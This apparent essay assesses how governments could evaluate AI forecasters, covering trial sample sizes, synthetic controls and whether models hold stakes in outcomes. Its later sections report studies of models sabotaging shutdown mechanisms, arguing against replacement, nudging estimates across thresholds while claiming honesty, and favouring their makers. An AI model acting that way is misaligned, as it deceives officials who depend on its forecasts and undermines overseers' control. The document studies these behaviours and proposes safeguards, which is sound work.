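| 50% | 40% | 385 | 77 |
| 50% | 30% | 91 | 18 |
| 50% | 20% | 36 | 7 |

The forecaster is unlikely to have an effect as large as those in the last two rows. If its advice changes only one decision in five, the success rate of those decisions would have to fall by 50 percentage points to lower the overall rate by ten.

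A short trial could easily mislead. After two years the government would have made ten decisions with the forecaster and ten without it. Even if the forecaster lowered the success rate from 50% to 40%, there would be a 41% chance that the decisions made with it included at least as many successes as the others. On average the two groups would differ by one success, but a difference would usually be statistically significant only if it were at least five. Naqvi and colleagues warn that when studies this small find a significant effect, they tend to exaggerate it, if it exists.

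These figures assume that the government randomizes each decision separately. Since officials in the same department share advice, it might have to randomize whole departments instead. Decisions within a department also tend to turn out alike, because the same people make them with the same budget, so each additional decision adds less information. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the number of cases by the design effect:

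design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

Here m is the number of decisions from each department. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how alike outcomes within a department are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In an example from Naqvi and colleagues, m is 20 and the ICC is 0.05, so the design effect is 1.95. With that design effect, the government would need about 1,500 decisions, which would take about 150 years. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most ICCs fall between 0 and 0.20. At 0.20 the trial would take about 370 years. Nobody seems to have measured the ICC for ministerial decisions.

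Few governments have the 75 departments that even the 150-year trial requires. With ten departments and an ICC of 0.05, a trial of any length would provide the equivalent of at most 10 / 0.05 = 200 independent decisions. It would fall far short of the 770 needed unless outcomes within a department became less alike over the decades.

### What a single success shows

People often judge an adviser by one famous success. Suppose a finance minister asks two forecasters whether a bank will survive the year if the state guarantees its deposits. One puts the chance of survival at 90% and the other at 60%. The state gives the guarantee and the bank survives.

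If one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 60%, and the event happens, the outcome is evidence for the first forecaster. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the first probability divided by the second, or 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Someone who was sure that one of the forecasters was right, but had no idea which, should raise their probability that it was the first only slightly, from 50% to 60%.

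If the bank had failed, the ratio would have been 0.1 / 0.4, or one quarter, and the first forecaster's chance of being right would have dropped to 20%. We therefore learn more from a failure than from a success when the forecast was confident. We would need eight successes in a row on similar questions to favour the first forecaster by more than 20 to 1, and one failure would cancel out more than three of them.

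In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) did similar calculations for elections. A forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time needs 24 presidential elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone who tosses a coin. Comparing two good forecasters takes much longer. If the favourite always has an 89% chance of winning, a forecaster who says 89% needs 2,588 years to have a 95% chance of beating one who says 85%.

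An AI forecaster can also answer hundreds of unrelated questions on a benchmark, which gives officials far more evidence of its general skill than one bank's case could. But Grimmer and colleagues doubt that skill at forecasting sports or congressional races is much evidence of skill at forecasting presidential elections, which pose their own problems. The same doubt applies to bank rescues. Officials have good reason to distrust a forecaster with a poor record elsewhere, but they can't tell from a good record how well it will do on a question unlike any it has faced.

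The calculation also assumes that the forecasts didn't affect the bank. Suppose the minister published the 90% forecast, and it reassured depositors so much that even the second forecaster would have raised its estimate to 90%. Both forecasters would then have given the same probability, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the bank's survival would not favour either of them.

### Substitutes for repeated cases

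A government can collect cases faster by pooling different kinds of decisions. *Generating Evidence to Guide Merger Enforcement* (Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg, 2009) reports that the American competition agencies carried out an average of 71 major merger investigations a year over the previous decade. At that rate, they would reach 770 investigations in about 11 years. If the agencies chose at random which investigations used an AI forecaster, the trial would fairly measure the forecaster's average effect on that mix of cases.

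But the mergers came from roughly 80 industries, and an average can be a poor guide to the next case. In the latest estimates by Bhattacharya and colleagues, the average effect of a merger on prices was between a fall of 0.6% and a rise of 1.0%. In the main analysis of their 2024 version, however, prices fell by at least 2.3% in a quarter of cases and rose by at least 5.3% in another quarter. The effects of a forecaster's advice could vary as much. For example, it could help with food companies but do harm with airlines. Pooling also requires a common measure of success, and it is hard to think of one that would cover both a merger and a war.

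Without randomization, the choice of cases can determine the answer. By 2009, researchers had published about twenty studies of past mergers, mostly in four industries, and the vast majority found price increases. Ashenfelter and colleagues explain that researchers had mostly picked mergers that the agencies had come close to opposing. Bhattacharya and colleagues, who included every large deal that met their criteria, found an average price change close to zero. They also studied different industries, so selection may not explain the whole difference. Still, officials who judged a forecaster by the decisions they remembered best would risk the same selection bias.

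#### Comparison with a mix of similar places

Another approach is to study one decision closely and estimate what would have happened without it. Ashenfelter and colleagues show why comparing events before and after the decision is not enough. They imagine that two oil refiners in the American Midwest merged at the start of 2008. Petrol there cost $3.03 a gallon just before, $4.03 six months later and $1.57 at the end of the year. Crude oil went from $96 a barrel to $140 and then to $39, so it would be wrong to attribute either change in the petrol price to the merger.

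Economists therefore look for a comparison market with the same costs and demand but no exposure to the merger. The FTC, a US competition agency, describes using such comparisons to check forecasts of a merger's effect on prices. But the most similar markets are often close enough for the merger to affect them too.

A whole country may have no single good match. The synthetic control method builds one from a weighted mix of other countries, with weights chosen so that the mix closely resembles the country before the decision. The estimated effect is the difference between the country and the mix afterwards. This assumes that the two would have continued to match without the decision, and that the decision didn't affect the countries in the mix. Abadie (2021), an economist who helped develop the method, warns in *Using Synthetic Controls* that careless applications can produce misleading estimates.

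German reunification is a standard example. Di Stefano and Mellace (2024), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, note that Austria has the largest weight, 0.42, in the mix of countries used to represent West Germany without reunification. But reunification probably affected Austria too. If it made Austrians $1,000 a year poorer, the mix would be $420 too low, and the estimated cost to West Germans would be $420 too small.

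Leaving Austria out makes the mix of comparison countries a worse match for West Germany before 1990. It also gives an estimated loss from reunification about two-fifths larger, on average, than Di Stefano and Mellace's method, which keeps Austria and corrects for reunification's effect on it. A related correction in *Synthetic Controls with spillover effects* (2024) raised the estimated loss from about 8% of income per head to 9.8%. The estimates all show a loss, but its size varies noticeably with how Austria is treated.

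Di Stefano and Mellace's correction works only if researchers know in advance which countries the decision might have affected. That is feasible for reunification but much harder for a banking crisis, since Laeven and Valencia find that such crises rarely stay within one country. A war between large powers might leave no unaffected country for comparison.

The method would probably work better for the shipyard. If a ministry had figures for many years before the loan, it could compare employment in the yard's town with employment in a mix of other ports. It would have to exclude ports whose yards compete for the same orders, because jobs lost there would make the loan look more successful than it was. Even a perfect comparison would measure only the effect of the loan, and the ministry would still have to work out whether the forecast had led to the loan.

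#### Scoring the steps along the way

Officials can check a forecaster before a war or a bank rescue is over by asking it dozens of smaller questions, such as whether deposits will fall by a tenth this month or whether a certain bridge will still be open in May. They can then see whether the forecasts were right early enough to change course.

Such questions provide less evidence than their number suggests, because one misjudgment can make many answers wrong. A forecaster that overestimates an army's morale may be wrong about every bridge. If the correlation between its errors is 0.2, then by the design effect formula, 50 answers provide only as much evidence as about 4.6 independent ones (50 / (1 + 49 × 0.2)).

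A forecaster may also predict the steps well but the result badly. Grimmer and colleagues simulated elections to compare The Economist's 2020 forecast with a forecaster that knew the true probabilities. Scores on individual states distinguished the two after 21 elections, but the average error in the national count of electoral votes, which decides the winner, still had not after 1,000. A forecaster can do well on many easy states and still misjudge the few that decide the election. Similarly, a forecaster could correctly predict a bank's withdrawals in most weeks but miss the one weekend when withdrawals ruin it.

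#### Tracing what the advice changed

The easiest substitute is for the minister to write down what she intends to do, and why, before she sees the forecast. If she then does exactly that, the forecast probably had little effect, and nobody needs to estimate what would have happened without it. If she changes her mind, officials know which decision to examine.

Randomizing only the decisions where the forecaster's advice conflicts with the original plan can also make a trial much shorter. Suppose they conflict in one decision out of five, and in those cases decisions succeed 75% of the time if officials keep to their plan and 25% if they follow the advice. Across all decisions, the success rates differ by only ten points, as in the 77-year trial. If someone who sees both the plan and the sealed forecast picks out the conflicts, and chance determines which course officials take in each, the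 trial needs only about 12 cases in each arm. At ten decisions a year, the government would collect those 24 conflicts in 12 years.

A minister who knows that a forecast is coming may write down a vague first impression instead of a considered plan, and the forecast will then seem to have changed more than it did. If her staff consulted the same system when they drew up her options, it could also have affected the decision before she wrote anything down. For a single decision, knowing that the forecast changed her mind doesn't show that the new choice was better. Officials would have to ask experts to judge the abandoned plan, much as Elmer and colleagues asked specialists which coma patients might have lived. Those experts would usually know how the real decision had turned out, which could bias their judgment.

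### Decisions that repeat

The medical methods suit many uses of AI forecasts in firms and agencies well. A bank decides on thousands of loan applications, a food agency chooses which restaurants to inspect, and a procurement office considers which suppliers are likely to deliver late. Unlike wars, the cases within each of these tasks resemble one another, most produce a clear result within months, and one usually has little effect on the next.

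An inspectorate can easily reach sample sizes that a cabinet cannot. Suppose an agency carries out 5,000 inspections a year and wants to know whether an AI forecaster helps it find serious violations. If the true rates of finding them are 50% with the forecaster and 40% without it, the agency can complete the 770 inspections needed for a trial in eight weeks. If it has to randomize inspectors rather than individual inspections, with 20 inspections each and an ICC of 0.05, it needs about 75 inspectors and 16 weeks. It could also repeat the trial whenever the supplier replaced the model.

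Routine decisions sometimes affect one another too. A restaurant may clean its kitchen because inspectors visited the one next door, and a supplier that wins one contract may have no capacity for another. Agencies can often solve this by randomizing whole districts. A bank has a different problem, since it never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can still compare total profit per application between branches that use the forecaster and branches that don't.

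Repeated decisions make up a large share of what governments and firms do, and perhaps most of what they will ask AI forecasters about. The medical comparison is therefore still useful, even though it fails for wars. Some decisions that look unique also contain parts that repeat. A central bank may face only one major rescue in a generation, but its supervisors regularly choose which banks to examine, and they could test a forecaster on those choices.

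We can't be sure how much such a test would show about the rescue, because officials who follow a forecast without much thought when scheduling an examination may argue over one for days when a large bank is failing. The rare decisions can also outweigh all the others. The 95 wars that Clauset studied range from 1,000 battle deaths to more than 16 million in the Second World War. Advice that improved decisions in the other 94 wars could still have increased total deaths if it had made that one worse, yet it would have scored very highly in a trial that counted successes.

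## Whether the forecaster gains from one outcome over another

When a decision is too rare for results to show whether an adviser is any good, people often ask what the adviser stands to gain. In the shipyard case, the minister who commissions the forecast may have promised the loan during an election campaign. The company that makes the forecaster may hope to sell software to the yard. Training may have biased the model towards answers that keep people in work. Any of these could move a forecast from 45% to 55%, and officials couldn't tell from the number. A register of interests could reveal the company's stake, and old campaign speeches could reveal the minister's promise, but neither would reveal a bias in the model.

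### Interests in medicine

A clinical risk score has no stake in the outcome and returns the same number whether the intensive care unit is full or empty. But people choose the score, enter the data and act on the result, and their interests have affected care, as when doctors feared lawsuits or exaggerated a patient's illness to help them get a transplant.

Shortages can also affect doctors' decisions. Researchers in Calgary reported in 2012 that when a patient suddenly deteriorated and no intensive care beds were free, doctors were more likely to switch the patient from resuscitation to comfort care. Hospital deaths did not rise significantly, so the shortage may have affected how patients died more than whether they died.

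Vendors have sold influence over doctors' decisions. In 2020 the American company Practice Fusion, whose software stored patients' records, agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. It had taken money from an opioid manufacturer to design on-screen alerts that would increase opioid prescriptions. The alerts looked like neutral clinical advice to doctors. A ministry would be in the same position if a shipbuilder secretly paid the supplier of the ministry's AI forecaster to skew its forecasts in the shipbuilder's favour.

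### How a model could acquire a stake

For a ministry's purposes, a model has a stake in an outcome if its answers shift towards that outcome for some reason other than accuracy, whether or not the model feels anything. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, trace this danger to two stages of training. Language models first learn to imitate text by people, who want to survive and get their way, and the models may reproduce those drives. Developers then reward answers that human evaluators like, which favours answers for their effect on the reader. A model can also acquire a stake through the scoring incentive described earlier, which favours forecasts that make events more predictable.

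These routes could bias the shipyard forecast in different directions. Through imitation, the forecaster might pick up a local newspaper's hopes for the yard. If it was rewarded for pleasing people, it might lean towards whatever the minister wants to hear. If it was rewarded for its score, it would have an incentive to favour refusing the loan, since the yard's closure would then be easy to predict.

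There is some evidence for the first two routes. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers trained on answers defending the model's continued operation, for instance because a shutdown would lose unfinished work. The researchers then tested them in 36 new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar threats. One conversation scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation because the model openly argued for staying in service, though it did not refuse or deceive. The experiment shows that imitation can carry over to new situations, but because the researchers deliberately put the drive into the training text, it does not show how often ordinary training has this effect.

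*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites 2023 questionnaires in which models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. It also warns that avoiding shutdown in a test does not show that a model has a motive.

That warning applies to the best-known results. *Existential Indifference* (2026) summarizes more than 100,000 trials of 13 models by Palisade Research. Several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete a task, in up to 97% of trials, even when instructed not to interfere. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its work may be giving too much weight to its first instruction, without aiming to survive.

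*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies and rates self-preservation as only "weakly plausible". In one study, which tested 16 models, harmful action was the only way for a model to preserve its goal, so the models may have been treating the scenario as a puzzle to solve. They may also have been playing a role. Neither study looked for subtle forms of self-preservation, such as hiding a capability, and a slanted forecast would be another subtle form.

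Two experiments tested something closer to advice. According to *Existential Indifference*, Migliarini and colleagues asked models to decide whether new software should replace old. Models playing the old system invented switching costs, which they dismissed when playing the replacement. A ministry that asked its forecaster whether to change suppliers might get a similarly biased answer.

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT and asked it to evaluate job candidates. A candidate who praised GPT scored 5.17 on average, and one who praised Gemini scored 4.98. When they told it that it was Gemini, the order reversed, with 5.05 for the candidate who praised GPT and 5.12 for the one who praised Gemini. Models favoured whatever matched their supposed identity in 20 of 24 such tests. Since the preference depends on the name in the prompt,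 it seems closer to role-play than to a settled interest, but the candidate who praised the other model still gets a lower score.

### Whether a stake changes the forecast

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, telling them that the user was considering investing in a particular AI company. Claude models, which Anthropic makes, gave a lower probability when that company was Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT models did not favor OpenAI in this way, and Google's Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

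Some models may have thought the question was about the named company's own prospects, in which case the name should affect the answer. The researchers therefore ran a second test, in which a tweet criticizing language models only tagged a company, and the question was whether any company would reach human-level AI with such models. Two Claude models still gave more favourable forecasts when the tweet tagged Anthropic. A forecast about a bubble can also be self-fulfilling, because investors who believe the bubble won't burst keep investing. A maker's interest could therefore affect both the forecast and the event.

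Another of their experiments used a threshold, like the minister's rule of lending only above 50%. The researchers asked models to estimate obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They told each model that the user would give money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of the threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's median answer when it wasn't told about the donation, so about half of an unbiased model's estimates should have fallen on each side. For Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 90% fell on the side that helped the good cause, compared with about 58% for GPT-5.6.

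Claude's summaries of its reasoning often included both a promise of an honest estimate and revisions to the figure that continued until it crossed the threshold. The bias didn't require an important consequence. It was at or near its strongest when the only consequence was whether the user and a friend would have to run 200 metres naked.

The giraffe question is artificial, and Betley and colleagues found that many of the biases they measured were small. They also developed the tests mainly on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair basis for ranking companies. Still, the experiment shows that a model can shift its estimate towards one that triggers a particular consequence, even when the prompt offers no reward for doing so. A ministry creates a similar opportunity for bias if it tells its forecaster what will happen when the forecast exceeds 50%.

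### A forecaster designed to have no stake

Bengio and colleagues propose to prevent the problem in training. Their design, Scientist AI, comes from LawZero, a non-profit research organization that Bengio founded. They call the design's predictor disinterested, meaning that its training gives it no stake in the outcomes its predictions cause.

The first part of the design deals with imitation. Suppose a union official writes that the shipyard is finished. An ordinary language model learns to produce similar sentences. The Scientist AI would instead learn that the official wrote this on a certain date, and would treat the yard's actual condition as an unknown to estimate. It would use the official's fears as evidence to explain, without adopting them.

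The second part is a rule called consequence invariance. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers may not reward it, correct it or choose between versions of it based on what happened after people acted on its answers. If the ministry refuses the loan after a forecast of 15% and the yard closes, the developers may not count the closure in the predictor's favour. The closure may still appear as an ordinary fact in the data for a later version.

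The predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) suggest asking it only hypothetical questions during training, such as how likely the yard would be to survive if the forecast were 15%, or if it were 60%. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure the answers are accurate. Heitzig's method has the same problem.

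An obvious objection is that a capable system could work out from general knowledge that ministers act on its forecasts, even if it had never been trained on an example. Bengio and colleagues accept this. Their reply is that knowing about an influence is different from having a reason to use it. A historian can know that a book will affect an election and still write what the evidence supports. On their account, a predictor would acquire such a reason only if training selected for it, which the rule forbids, or by accident. They argue that accidents would be rare, using a bound that amounts to

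chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error × most that training can multiply that share.

If, at every level of error, at most one possible predictor in a million were dangerous, and training could multiply that share by at most 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. These figures are only illustrative. The argument for a small share is that these harms require many coordinated wrong answers, which a predictor would be very unlikely to give by chance. The argument for a small multiplier is that nothing in training favours dangerous predictors. The objection is strongest against this second assumption, because some skill that training rewards might happen to go with pursuing goals. Bengio and colleagues recognize that such accidental links are possible and have to assume that they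 are weak.

The bound also gives little reassurance about the shipyard case. It covers harms that require many false answers or very large errors, but moving a single forecast from 48% to 52% is enough to change the minister's decision. Consequence invariance would still remove one reason for such a shift, but the theorem doesn't show that these shifts would be rare.

The interests of the people who make or use the predictor could also affect its forecasts. When several forecasts would each come true if issued, Bengio and colleagues would have a separate program choose among them by explicit rules that outsiders can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the one that commits to least about the future. Explicit rules are better than an unexplained choice, but the maker or the client has to write them. The maker could also slant the data, which Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does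 not cover. And if a ministry renewed its contract because the forecasts it had acted on came true, it would restore the feedback that the design removes. The design is still a proposal, and the paper sets out what the conversion of text must achieve but does not give a finished method.

### What the maker gains

Governments already use models from companies they regulate. In August 2025 the United States announced deals that let federal agencies use OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems for $1. An official could ask one of these systems whether a strict liability law would drive AI investment abroad, or whether a merger between two AI companies would raise prices. The system's maker would have a stake in the answer to either question.

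In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) looked for this kind of bias by asking 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from four of the companies were easier on their own maker than on the others. On a scale where 1 would mean the most favourable possible treatment of the maker and the harshest possible treatment of everyone else, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. They found no evidence of this bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

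These scores are low, but Finke and Casper note that a usable model could never score near 1 and that nobody would notice the bias in ordinary use. They can't tell whether companies intended the bias, produced it by accident (for example by training on their employees' writing) or had no part in it. The four companies' newest models were the least biased, which may be because they have improved or because they are better at recognizing a test. The experiment tested commentary, so it doesn't show that the same models would misstate a probability. However, like Betley and colleagues' forecasting test, it found a bias concerning Anthropic and none in Google's favour.

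Bias can also enter through the evidence a model selects. Betley and colleagues had models list research relevant to a choice between an interesting job and a better-paid one. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job, which supports taking the better-paid one. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when Anthropic was offering the better-paid job, but in only 15% when the user would have been leaving Anthropic. Such a list could mislead even if every citation were genuine, and an official who received a forecast with 200 sources would struggle to notice what was missing.

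A model's direct answers may not reveal how it behaves in a longer task. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) measured how much models favoured their own maker's services when writing software. In direct answers, GPT-5.4 showed no clear bias, and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned 4.5 percentage points away from Google. When they worked as agents, carrying out a series of steps, GPT-5.4 leaned 6.9 points towards OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned 16.3 points towards Google. AI forecasters usually work as agents, so a ministry should test the whole system it intends to use.

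### How an adviser could move a decision

A biased forecaster can affect a decision through its arguments as well as the number it forecasts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. The strongest human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

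AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false. When the researchers limited AI to messages of about 50 words at human speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it. A ministry could therefore ask for a probability and one paragraph of reasons instead of having a long conversation. This would reduce the AI's influence but not remove it, since those debaters still moved opinion by nearly ten points.

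The participants were members of the public who had signed up for online studies, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. Officials who know a subject well may be harder to persuade, although AI's advantage shrank only from 7.0 to 5.4 points among participants who knew more. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points typically ten months later, but this offers little protection if the minister signs the loan the same week.

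### What the client gains

The client can bias a forecast even if the model and its maker don't. A minister who wants to make a loan could ask several systems and quote the most hopeful forecast, or word the question to one system in a way that favours the loan.

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) measured how much the wording matters by asking 16 models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, for the chance that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged about 110% for GPT-5.4 and about 95% for Claude Opus 4.6. With a total of 110%, a supporter of the loan who asked how likely the yard was to survive might hear 60%, while an opponent who asked how likely it was to close might hear 50%.

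Fourteen of the models had totals above 100%, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimism. The measure doesn't quite support that name, because a model that raised the chance of whatever the question mentioned would also exceed 100%, while a model that was equally hopeful in both wordings would score exactly 100%. An official can still ask both questions and check the sum without knowing what causes the gap.

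The client also decides what background to supply. In the same study, GPT-5.4's forecasts differed by about 20 points depending on whether the background included one added favourable sentence or one added unfavourable sentence. Some of this difference is justified, because details such as a founder's experience are relevant to a start-up's chances. But a minister's staff could supply only the facts that help their case.

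### Which medical safeguards carry over

Medicine relies heavily on disclosure. American law requires drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors, and a ministry could require suppliers to declare their investments, large customers and lobbying positions. But the evidence on whether disclosure corrects the advice is discouraging. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore paid advisers more when other people overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose this gave even higher estimates than those who did not, and their listeners did not discount them enough. Claude Fable 5's behaviour in the job experiment was somewhat similar. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 58% of its reasoning summaries when Anthropic was making the offer, but its answers still leaned towards Anthropic.

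Hiding the interest from the forecaster may work better. Betley and colleagues asked AI agents to choose the best of several answers. The answers all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models, and the agents favoured certain names. A general instruction to be fair removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's, while an instruction to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. Officials could likewise replace company names with letters before asking about a contract, just as trials such as STEPCARE keep treatment details from the doctor who assesses the patient. Replacing the names fails when the description identifies the company, or when the forecaster has to research the company to answer.

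A ministry can also test for bias by reversing what a high forecast leads to. It could ask for the yard's chances with the loan, telling the system in half the runs that a forecast above 50% will lead to the loan and in the other half that it will lead to a refusal. Those chances should be the same under both rules, as long as the forecast doesn't leak, so a consistent gap between the answers would be hard to explain without bias. But a system that recognized the test might show less bias during it than in real use.

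Separating roles may be the most useful safeguard to copy from medicine. In most American states, a doctor who declares a patient dead may not take part in removing or transplanting the organs. A government could let its statistics office write the questions, choose the background material and obtain the forecasts, while the department that wants the loan sees only the results. This deals with the client's stake in the outcome better than the other safeguards do, but it can't remove a bias in the model itself, which would affect the forecasts whichever office requested them.

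### When every adviser uses the same model

A second opinion helps if the second adviser is likely to make different mistakes. Two doctors who trained at different hospitals may disagree about a coma patient for good reasons. If two forecasting companies build on the same language model, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, even if their names, prices and research methods differ.

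Suppose a ministry consults five advisers and the correlation between their errors is 0.8. By the design effect formula, their forecasts are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent ones. If the correlation were 0.2, they would be equivalent to about 2.8. Averaging would not remove a bias shared by all five, and their agreement would make officials more confident in the biased forecast. Asking in another language would probably not help much either. When Cho and Koshiyama compared 17 models in six languages, the variation between models was 4.7 times the variation between languages.

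Ministries should therefore ask suppliers which underlying model they use, and get at least one forecast from a system built on another company's model. Finke and Casper give similar advice to journalists and researchers who work on political subjects. This should help when the question is about a single AI company, because its rivals have no reason to protect it.

It helps less with questions that affect the whole industry. Every large AI company might lose from a strict liability law, so their models could all exaggerate its costs. Finke and Casper's test would miss this because it compares how models treat their own maker with how they treat other AI companies. A model equally lenient to all of them would score zero. Betley and colleagues' company comparisons would miss it too. On such questions, a ministry also needs forecasts from people outside the industry, who should write down their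 estimates before they consult any AI system.
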